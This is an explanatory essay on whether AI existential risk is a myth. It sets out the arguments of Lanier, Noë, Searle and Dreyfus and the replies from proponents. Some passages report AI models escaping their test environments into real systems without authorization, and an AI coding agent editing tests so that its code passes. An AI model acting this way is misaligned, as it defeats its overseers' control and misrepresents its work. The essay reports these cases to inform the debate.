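# Is AI Risk a Myth? The Argument That Superintelligence Talk Misreads Machine Learning, and the Replies

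## What the dispute is about

Some researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could one day exceed human abilities so far that people lose control of it, and that humanity could die out as a result. These proponents disagree about how likely that is, but they think the threat is real enough to act on. Skeptics deny or strongly doubt it. Two of them, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the philosopher Alva Noë, think the fear rests on a misreading of what the machines do. Other skeptics have different reasons, and "AI risk is a myth" can mean at least five things.

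The proponents worry mostly about superintelligence, a term whose usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and scientific creativity. This definition excludes a program that only plays chess. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no single person can, but are not single intellects and are much worse than a person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would consist of and whether it would be conscious.

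*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This includes extinction, but also a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Bostrom judges risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because there was reason for doubt at the time. Under this definition, a skeptic needs some positive reason to be confident that the danger is absent or negligible. Many skeptics reject this requirement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, calls estimates of annihilation useless and complains that people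 use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

The argument became front-page news in September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His main concern, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), was recursive self-improvement, in which a future AI automatically improves its own capabilities. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, put the audience at more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. His post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic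 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), gave his personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He was talking about future systems, and GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models low. Within days the heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #81*.

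### From text prediction to agents

Most of the argument in 2026 concerns language models. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. For example, given "She put the kettle on to make some", a model might assign a probability of 0.71 to "tea", 0.14 to "coffee" and 0.03 to "soup", with the other 0.12 spread over the rest of its vocabulary (these numbers are invented). To produce text, the computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

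At the start of training, the model's weights are random and its predictions are useless. The training program takes a passage of text and compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next. It measures the error as the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.71 and "soup" 0.03, the loss is about 0.34 when the next word is "tea" and about 3.5 when it is "soup". An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. No one writes individual facts into the model during this stage, which is called pretraining.

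In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds that training a predictor on a very large body of data produces intelligence, which the many other techniques in use mostly harness. He describes this training as simpler and harder to interpret than ordinary engineering. A skeptic will point out that even OpenAI's chief scientist describes the system as a predictor. A proponent will answer that prediction seems to have been enough to produce a great deal of intelligence, and that nobody can tell from the training rule what happens inside the system.

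Language models' predictions have also been improving quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. From 2022 the average loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gives the right token used to grow by about 2 percent a year and now grows by about 17 percent. A lower loss does not by itself show which new abilities a model has gained, and skeptics and proponents will interpret the figures differently.

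After pretraining, a model can continue a text but won't necessarily answer a question. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample answers and people's preferences between answers, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Suppose the task is to write code that sorts a list of dates. The model produces many attempts, an automatic test runs each one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable. The test scores each attempt on whether it works, regardless of how closely it resembles human writing. So "it only predicts what a person would have written" is a fair description of pretraining but a poor one of the finished model, although that model's training still starts with human text.

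This later training has grown more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, reviews "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. According to heise online's news article *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts found that gains in ability increasingly came from training after pretraining. OpenAI's loss figures, published later that year, suggest that progress in pretraining has since sped up too.

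The last step is to let the model act. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a plain account of how this works. An AI agent, explains Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, is an ordinary computer program that goes round a loop:

1. The program sends the language model a description of the goal and the current state of affairs, and asks for a next step.
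2. It carries out whatever the model's answer describes, such as running a command or opening a web page.
3. It records what happened and returns to the first step.

The model's weights stay fixed while the loop runs, and only the text it receives changes. But the loop executes the commands the model predicts, so if the model predicts a command that deletes a file, the loop deletes it. Standard coding agents have long lists of commands they will not execute. Newport objects to agents that lack such limits and run for days with hacking tools and no supervision. He thinks Hubinger is talking about these agents, which seems only partly right, since Hubinger's stated worry was about later systems that improve themselves.

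As of December 2026, millions of software developers use such agents daily to write and debug code. Lambert thinks extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he describes current models as superhuman at pursuing goals in mathematics and software engineering. He counts among the year's breakthroughs an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Over the summer, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into real computer systems without authorization. Abilities remain uneven, though. Early in the year the international review still found models failing at simple tasks such as counting objects, and Lambert sees massive limitations in their intuition and creativity.

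### Five claims under one name

Someone who knows all this and still calls AI risk a myth may be making any of these claims:

1. The systems do not think or understand. Noë says this of computers in general, and Lanier says that the apparent mind is other people's work, recombined.
2. Their methods cannot reach general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Newport holds a neighbouring view: agents built on language models cannot, on their own, become superintelligent.
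3. Even a very capable system would have no goals that set it against people. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued this for years. The journalist Carl Franzen does so too: Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it.
4. The danger lies in people and in physical devices, and the software is no threat by itself. Franzen accepts the part about people, and worries much more about humans who use AI to hurt other humans.
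5. The story of danger serves someone's interests. Many critics of the AI companies hold this.

Most of these claims do not imply the next, though it is easy to assume they do. For example, "it does not think" does not imply "it will never be generally intelligent". Chess programs beat every human player, yet hardly anyone believes that they understand chess as a grandmaster does. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by performance, so Noë could be completely right about thinking and a superintelligence could still arrive. Understanding can also exist without danger, since a small child understands a good deal and is no threat to anyone. To get from the absence of thought to a limit on ability, a skeptic needs the further premise that some of the tasks that matter cannot be done without understanding. Some skeptics do defend that premise. Their argument then depends mainly on it, and tests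 can check its predictions.

Limits on what AI systems can do would not make them safe. Newport calls the talk of extinction "deranged", but in the same essay he calls for action against the companies because "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". He compares giving hacking tools to a long-running agent to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. Lambert, who is also skeptical about existential risk, thinks that AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating. If the two are right about the limits of AI's abilities, the worst outcome is ruled out for as long as developers keep to present methods, but many other bad outcomes remain possible.

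A system's goals are separate from its ability and from whether it thinks. A chess program has no desires in the ordinary sense, but every move it makes still works against its opponent. In 2002, Bostrom described a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine need not be conscious or bear a grudge to do this. The example is fanciful and shows only that such a combination of ability and goals is conceivable.

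The two writers who deny that AI would have hostile goals, Pinker and Franzen, do so for nearly opposite reasons. Pinker argues that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not bring a wish to dominate. Franzen argues that enough intelligence does bring a goal, and that the goal is benign. Proponents can agree with Pinker that goals don't come from intelligence, but they will then ask where an AI's goals do come from and who has checked them. Franzen's view contradicts what proponents call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He also argues, separately, that people would have other, comparably powerful AI systems to fight back with.

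The claim that people and devices are the real danger also doesn't depend on whether AI systems have goals at odds with ours. A system with such goals could be harmless because nobody had connected it to anything, and one without them could do great damage by blundering, which is roughly what Newport expects. The part of the claim about physical devices looks weaker than it once did, because the harm in the summer's incidents was unauthorized access to computers, which a program can gain without controlling any machinery. The part about people is harder to dismiss, because people built those agents, equipped them and left them running. But people can be responsible even when the software did something nobody asked for, and a proponent would usually assert both.

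Critics also say that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect the incumbents. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people took it for either a blunder or "fear marketing". The charge fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). Hubinger still worked there. If the fear were meant to sell the product, one would expect insiders to be calmer in private than in public, but Coxon describes executives who soften their language for the press and admit to colleagues that they are afraid. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter in July asking the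 US government to support ways of pacing development.

This is decent evidence that many of them are sincere, though they could still be wrong. Newport doubts the commercial explanation. He thinks the companies could drop their most dangerous agents and lose almost no revenue, and he suspects a quasi-religious belief in salvation through technology. Lambert also remarks on a "religious energy" among laboratory staff. The size of the audience doesn't show whether the warning is true either. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, against more than 100 million for Coxon's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to the public having since turned against data centres, and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief,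 whether true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

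## Jaron Lanier's argument that there is no AI, only people's work recombined

Lanier thinks the technology is real and useful, but he objects to the story that it is producing a new kind of creature. He was chief scientist of the company whose purchase brought Google into face recognition. As UnHerd noted in 2023, he has worked at Microsoft since 2006, under an agreement that lets him speak his mind as long as he doesn't speak for the company. He set out his case in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk for the online magazine Edge that November, after Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had called AI a threat to humanity's existence. He argues that people use "AI" both for a set of useful techniques and for a mythology about making a successor to the human species. He thinks the mythology does harm whether people welcome the successor or dread it, and that AI is probably more of a threat as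 "a fake thing" than it would be as a real one.

### How the story does harm

His main example is machine translation. For about three decades researchers tried and failed to find a compact algorithm that could translate between two languages with little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that they could instead collect a very large number of real translations, match phrases in a new document against them, and assemble a translation from the matches. The output was rough but usable, and Lanier calls it a benefit to the world. But the method depends on human translators, who have to keep supplying new examples because slang and current events change every day. The companies gather these examples from millions of people without telling or paying them, and present services like this as magical personas with names such as Siri or Cortana, which hides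 the translators' work.

A common reply is that new technology always destroys some trades, as cars put buggy-whip makers out of business. Lanier answers that translation software still needs translators, whereas cars don't need buggy whips. He also rejects the idea that free online services are enough payment. A musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on the day her child is ill, and people invented protections such as savings and formal employment to get through such days. These arguments are about credit and pay, so they would be just as good if the software translated better than any human.

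Recommendation systems have a different problem, which is that they base new recommendations on choices their earlier ones influenced. Suppose a film service puts a thriller on its front page and a tenth of its customers watch it. The company can record this as evidence of their tastes, but many of them may have watched the film because it was on the front page. Lanier says that such a system could measure tastes only by observing people its suggestions had not affected, and that without this baseline nobody can tell measurement from manipulation. This is a little too strong, since a company can withhold recommendations from a random group of customers and compare their choices with those of other customers. That would show the effect of this month's suggestions, though not of growing up with them. Lanier expects this kind of AI to fail by producing "mass incompetence", with people deferring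 to programs that no longer measure anything.

Lanier also compares belief in superintelligence to religion. Both involve an end of days and a supreme power that people should hold in awe. He thinks the economic effect is similar too, since workers who built pyramids for a god benefited an elite, and translators who supply examples "for the AI" now enrich the owners of the biggest computers. The resemblance may explain why some people find the belief attractive, but it can't show that the belief is false, because an accurate forecast of a catastrophe would also include a turning point and something to fear. People dispute whether the story of danger enriches the companies. The comparison also seems to fit AI's enthusiasts better than the people who want to stop them.

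Lanier has a better argument against confident forecasts. Accelerating progress does not show that a goal is near unless one knows how far away the goal is, and nobody knew how far away human-level AI was. Some people concerned about AI risk agreed at the time. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied to the Edge discussion in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He denied that the case for concern rested on exponential progress, and said that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. Those scientists' median estimate was a 50 percent chance by 2050.

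### The killer drones

Lanier then uses a thought experiment to address whether AI could destroy civilization. Suppose somebody designs a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists make large numbers of them and start killing people at random, faster than anyone can shut the drones down. In another, a self-directed AI takes over 3-D printers and does the same. Lanier thinks the difference hardly matters, because the problem comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. Even a random process could do the damage with enough drones. He argues that society must stop killer drones from spreading whether or not AI ever exists, and he sees talk about autonomous algorithms as a way of avoiding that political problem. He adds that no algorithm at the time was good enough to run such an attack.

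The thought experiment keeps the drones the same and changes only who controls them. The controller makes no difference if the number of drones and their targets are also the same, but the controller normally decides how many drones to build, whom to attack and what to do when the police find the workshop. In Lanier's own second scenario, the AI takes over other people's printers before any drone flies. It gets an actuator for itself by gaining control of computers, which a random process could hardly do.

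Muehlhauser made a related reply in a note to his article. He wrote that saying the AI would matter little compared with the actuators is like saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. MIRI's current president, Nate Soares, made a similar argument at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. He said that 10,000 people put naked on the savanna will eventually work their way up to nuclear weapons, so humanity isn't dangerous because somebody handed it guns.

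But humanity took a very long time to do that, and started with hands. A program with no way of affecting anything outside itself would be harmless however intelligent it was. Muehlhauser and Soares show that an intelligent agent with one general-purpose actuator can use it to get others, so it matters a great deal whether software already has such an actuator.

A program that writes code can act through any computer that runs the code, and a program that can move money can pay people to do physical work. Muehlhauser mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in answer to another contributor who doubted that AIs had yet made decisions their creators regretted. In August 2012 the firm's automated trading software sent a flood of unintended orders and lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, which nearly bankrupted the company. The incident shows that software can do great damage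 through an ordinary connection to the stock market, without any special device. It is weak evidence about software that pursues a harmful aim against resistance, because this was a blunder and staff stopped it the same morning.

Lanier could answer that a market connection is also an actuator, and that people should control it. This seems right but incomplete. Developers who refuse to give an AI agent passwords or a payment card are doing what he recommends. But while a government can try to ban killer drones, almost every office needs network connections, and agents are useful largely because they have them. To decide which programs can safely have such access, people need to know what the programs are likely to do with it, and that depends on the algorithm.

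### "There is no AI"

Language models let Lanier state his view more simply. Lanier (2023), in *OY, A.I*, an essay written in the first weeks after ChatGPT became famous, says that there is no AI, only a new way for people to collaborate in which computers mash up their writing and art. Jaron Lanier's website lists two later *New Yorker* essays, "There Is No A.I." in April 2023 and "How to Picture A.I." in March 2024. In May 2026 he made the case again on StarTalk, Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports that Lanier compared a language model to Wikipedia, a vast document by many people, except that the model's contributors are less visible and far fewer of them volunteered.

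In an essay for USC Annenberg, *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he explains in three steps how such a system makes a picture:

1. Developers train a network of statistical measurements to recognise things, such as whether a picture shows a cat or a dog.
2. They train a gigantic version on an enormous amount of data, so that it can match a great many pictures with the words people put next to them.
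3. They run the process in reverse. The program starts with random snow, makes a random change, and keeps the change if the network rates the result as more like a cat. After enough rounds, a cat appears.

A user can also ask for several qualities at once, such as a watercolour of a cat with a parachute playing a mandolin. The program then has to find a way to fit the parachute to the cat, and the pictures people made may not show how. Lanier describes this as random stabs, constrained by people's data. His account is simplified, because most image generators learn to remove noise rather than test random changes one by one, and language models work in another way.

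In the same essay, Lanier writes that thinking of AI as a creature and thinking of it as a collaboration are "equivalent from a strict technical point of view". This matters for the dispute about risk because, if he is right, the claim that "there is no AI" implies nothing about what the systems can or can't do. For example, a program that can break into a bank could still do so if people called it a collaboration instead of a creature.

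Lanier prefers his own description for practical reasons. He told UnHerd that people who believe they face an alien mind have no idea how to regulate it, and that he refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development because it still mystified the technology. He also worries that the belief weakens people's judgement. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if a human judge can't tell its answers from a person's, and Lanier points out that this could happen because the judge has become stupid.

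He does make some factual claims in that interview, for example that the models contain no representation of ideas or meaning. Researchers can test that claim, and it doesn't follow from the claim that people made the data.

Lanier accepts that the technology is dangerous. He told UnHerd, "I think the threat is real", and described himself as not "anti-doomist". He thinks people could destroy themselves with these systems, mainly by trusting software too much and confusing themselves "into extinction with our own code". This is hard to reconcile with his essay of four months earlier, which called charities' efforts to stop AI from killing everyone "unintelligible". He probably meant that it makes no sense to treat software as an enemy with a will, and that people should work on how they build, sell and use it.

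Lanier compares AI to the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. He blames how Boeing sold the aircraft, withheld information and trained pilots, and says the core capability was not at fault. But the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, and Boeing had to change both the software and the training before the plane could carry passengers again. The case supports his point that people were responsible, but it is a poor example of a tool that was harmless in itself.

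### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make a similar argument to Lanier's in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They call it a fundamental mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents. Cultural technologies such as writing, print and internet search let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies also reorganise information so that very large numbers of people can coordinate. For example, a price summarises who makes a product and who wants it, and it is useful to buyers and sellers even though it leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model gives a similarly incomplete summary of human text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's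 answers.

This version is more definite than Lanier's about what to expect. Developers train the models to be accurate on average, so the models should do best in situations that are common in their data and worst in rare or entirely new ones. Farrell and colleagues also say that making the models bigger won't turn them into agents. One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, is blunter in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He thinks worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable minds makes about as much sense as having nightmares about feral card catalogues. If a user tells a model to "be an agent", he says, it only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

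That may well be true of the text a model produces. But developers connect language models to programs that carry out their output, which nobody does with a card catalogue, and a command has the same effect even if the model was only imitating an agent.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies isn't reassuring either. Farrell and colleagues link the 2008 financial crisis to central banks that watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing. A follow-up, *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), describes such systems as regularly indifferent, and sometimes hostile, to the fates of particular people. On this view, AI could still do enormous harm without any machine planning it. Farrell and colleagues also limit their claim to large models. In the 2025 article, they saw no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day investigate the world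 and design its own goals, since human brains do, but they judged that all existing systems were very far from this.

### Data dignity

Lanier wants developers to make the people behind the models visible again and to pay them, a proposal he calls data dignity. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), which summarises his talk on the first *New Yorker* essay, describes a program that would calculate which contributions most influenced each output. People whose contributions were particularly important would get a share of the money. He models the proposal on the Talmud, whose page layout shows who made each comment. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports that he compared the idea to citation in science in an April 2026 lecture.

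Farrell and Shalizi point out that anyone with the right access to a model and its training text can do this kind of tracing with a statistical tool called the influence function. It estimates how much more or less likely an output would have been if one training document had counted for slightly more. If document z gets a small extra weight ε, the model's best weights shift by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Here θ is the model's trained weights, L(z, θ) is its loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data, which describes how that loss curves around θ. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the output's log probability gives the approximate change in that log probability, and dividing by ε gives the document's influence.

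H has as many rows as the model has weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that the influence on a typical output was spread over many documents, which would make most payments tiny. Suppose a customer pays ten cents for a picture, and half the credit goes to 20 illustrators and the other half to ten million other people. Each illustrator gets a quarter of a cent, and each of the others gets five billionths of a dollar. Data dignity could pay an artist whose style thousands of customers ask for, but most contributors would earn little.

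Lanier also presents tracing a model's output to its human sources as a way to make AI safer. When a chatbot behaves strangely, he says, developers should find the source it is drawing on, such as a soap opera or fan fiction, and they could learn to turn off the influence of malicious or incompetent sources. He prefers this to asking an AI not to hurt people, as if it were a creature, because genies in old stories twist the wishes they are given. Proponents of the AI risk argument also worry that a system will follow instructions in harmful ways, so they have good reason to welcome better tracing and filtering. How much these methods help depends on how much of a system's behaviour comes from people's data.

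### Does human origin set a limit?

Some systems learn without human examples, and games give the clearest cases. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning from records of human games. DeepMind's researchers then left the records out. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess, had only the rules and learned by self-play:

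1. A neural network, which at first has random weights, takes a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these numbers to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would have chosen.
3. The system plays both sides of a game in this way until one side wins or the game is drawn.
4. The training program adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result.

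After millions of such games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, winning 155 and losing 6. For comparison, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained a similar Go network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it was a weaker player.

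AlphaZero did not get its skill by recombining people's games, and in Go the human examples seem to have held the earlier program back. This doesn't transfer directly to language models. A board game has exact rules and an undisputed result, and a computer can easily play it millions of times, but most activities outside games lack these features.

Mathematics and programming are partly like that, because a program can check many of the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a pretrained language model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it people's worked examples. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right, so the model could earn it by methods that nobody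 had demonstrated.

Lanier could reply that this process still depends on people, who wrote the rules of chess, built the search program, chose the mathematics problems and supplied the text for pretraining. That is true, and it is a good reason to hold them responsible for the results. But their involvement doesn't limit how good the results can be, just as the person who sets an exam doesn't limit how well a student can do.

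A finding by Yang Yue and colleagues, also from 2025, is stronger evidence for Lanier's view. Given many attempts at each problem, the original pretrained language models eventually solved as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning, or more. In these models, the extra training seems mainly to have made good answers more likely, while the ability to produce them had already come from human text. But the models were fairly small and their reinforcement learning was modest by the standards of 2026, and AlphaZero shows that the method can achieve much more when the task suits it.

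Lanier doesn't say that recombination has a limit. The cat with the parachute is his own example of a program solving a new problem, and in a lecture that Brown University reported, he said that sifting human knowledge in this way could lead to new scientific theories. People who use his argument to show that superintelligence is impossible are adding the premise that recombination has a limit.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for data dignity. At the museum debate, Soares described how Anthropic's coding agent, asked to write a program that passes certain tests, sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. He thinks training a model to pass lots of tests could produce this habit. If he is right, removing every dishonest programmer's work from the training data might not stop the agent from learning to cheat. Developers would have to change the scoring so that cheating no longer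 earned a higher score.

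## Alva Noë's argument that computers cannot think

Lanier's argument about where the systems' abilities come from leaves open whether they could ever be minds. Alva Noë, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that they could not. In his view, a thinking creature must have something at stake, and a computer has nothing at stake. In *Rage against the machine*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon in autumn 2024, he accepts that AI is changing science, industry and warfare and that people must come to terms with its dangers, but he objects to "bogus claims about machine minds".

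### Turing's game and the piano

Noë traces the mistake to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator reads typed answers from a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

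Noë's case against this runs roughly as follows:

1. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with the question of whether a machine could do well in his game.
2. The game replaces speech with typed text. A computer needs inputs from a finite alphabet, which someone has to define by physical properties alone. Text meets this condition. Speech doesn't, because it is a bodily activity that depends on the people and the situation.
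3. The game also replaces ordinary human dealings with play under fixed rules, where everyone knows what counts as winning.
4. Real speech, real games and real skill include struggling with the rules, objecting to them and changing them along the way.
5. Computers have no concerns of their own, so they have nothing to struggle with. They make moves in people's games, but they make no new games and invent no new language.
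6. Computers therefore do not think.

The conclusion that computers cannot think follows only if thinking requires this kind of struggle. Noë supports this premise mainly with examples. Someone learning the piano has to adapt their hands, feet and posture to a machine of about 12,000 parts that other people designed. A person finds this adaptation hard, while a player piano just follows its mechanism. Noë thinks good players make music out of the difficulty, sometimes by slapping the instrument or shouting. He calls the general pattern "entanglement", meaning that nobody can separate doing a thing from criticising how one does it. In conversation, for example, people constantly ask each other what they mean and object to each other's words, and over time this changes the language.

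Noë had made simpler versions of the argument in blog posts for American public radio. In *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (NHPR, 2014), he wrote that clocks keep time but don't know what time it is. In the same way, he argued, IBM's computer Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, answered no questions, because people were using it to play. He argued that an amoeba is smarter than either because it seeks food and has a life to keep going. He would start worrying about superhuman machines once IBM had built one with an amoeba's agency and awareness. In *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (NHPR, 2017), he wrote that AI's big problem was autonomy more than intelligence, and that even the smartest computers were tools whose intentions were really ours. In a May 2025 lecture that starts from the same picture of the mind, he proposed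 that consciousness, like love, is the work of making relationships, according to The Stanford Daily's *Berkeley philosopher challenges traditional views of love and consciousness* (2025).

### Dreyfus and Searle

Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two older philosophers at Berkeley, had attacked AI long before Noë did. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence and Why It Persists* (2023) groups them as the "old-school" critics, but each thought machines lacked something different.

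Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that skill does not consist of following rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor names, while an experienced driver does it by feel. Writing down more rules doesn't help, because each rule needs others about when it applies. People avoid this regress because they have a body and are already in a situation that matters to them. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was attacking, whose rules were written by hand, but nobody writes such rules into a language model. In 1992 he accepted that neural networks escape part of his criticism, but argued that a network would have to share people's needs and have something like a human body to generalise as people do. Chess suggests a way round this requirement. Dreyfus described strong players as seeing at a glance where to look, and programs eventually beat them by examining millions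 of positions instead.

In his best-known argument, from *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands none of it. Searle argues that a computer running a program only does what he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't, and Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not know a word. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs. He answered that the cameras would only send him more symbols, so progress in robotics could count against Dreyfus's argument but hardly against Searle's.

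The thought experiment assumes that the answers are perfect, so it can't show that a machine without understanding would perform worse. If the questions were about how to break into a power company's network, the people outside could use the answers just as well.

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes Searle's conclusion that computers rising up to kill us are "not a real danger", because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle anticipated the reply that behaviour is what counts. He granted that nobody needs to care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly aeroplanes and win at chess. But he held that the fear of a malicious superintelligence depends on the malice being real, and that real malice requires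 consciousness.

That is a fair answer to someone who fears malice, but Bostrom worried mainly about machines that pursue a goal without any ill will. Searle doesn't explain why a computer that can fly an aeroplane without being conscious couldn't also crash it into a building.

### What thinking is, and what machines will fail to do

Noë makes two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. Sometimes he explains what he takes thinking or doing to be, and sometimes he reports or predicts that machines fail at something. Only the second kind could help anyone judge how dangerous AI will become.

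| Noë's words | Kind of claim | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Computers don't actually do anything" | What doing is | A better account of the word "do", but no test result |
| "They don't have concerns of their own" | Mostly what a concern is | Very little, if only living things can have concerns |
| "it isn't possible formally to specify the inputs and the outputs" of speech | Technical claim | A program that works directly with sound |
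| "they make no new games" | Report, and by implication a prediction | A game that a program made |
| "They invent no new language" | Report, and by implication a prediction | A code or notation that a program made |
| "no computer can do this" (make meaning) | Unclear | Depends on whether making meaning has any outward sign |

Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* takes the first of these to mean that computers are not autonomous and don't engage with the world as self-sufficient beings. In that sense Watson did not compete, but it still beat the two human champions.

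Taken literally, Noë's claim about games was already false when he made it. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi, which recombined the rules of existing board games and tested the results by playing them, produced a game called Yavalath. A player wins by getting four pieces in a row, but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher put it on sale, and people play it. Noë could answer that Ludi had no wants, and that it was Browne who wanted a new game. That is true, but it relies on the claim about concerns.

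Noë's claim about speech also looks wrong. A compact disc stores sound as 44,100 numbers a second for each channel, each with one of 65,536 possible values. Those values are a finite alphabet defined in purely physical terms, and current voice systems take in and produce speech in a broadly similar form. Noë could fairly say that a recording leaves out the situation, since the same "fine" can end a quarrel or prolong it. This makes speech hard to interpret, but it doesn't stop a formal system from handling it.

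Turing had answers to some of this. Noë calls the switch to typed text a sleight of hand, but Turing openly said that he wanted to separate intellectual from physical abilities, so that a machine would not be penalized for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Noë denies that the two can be separated. His complaint about imitation is stronger. One of Turing's imagined players takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100, as a person might. Turing also conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. His game could miss such a machine, but he thought this wouldn't matter if a machine could be built to play well.

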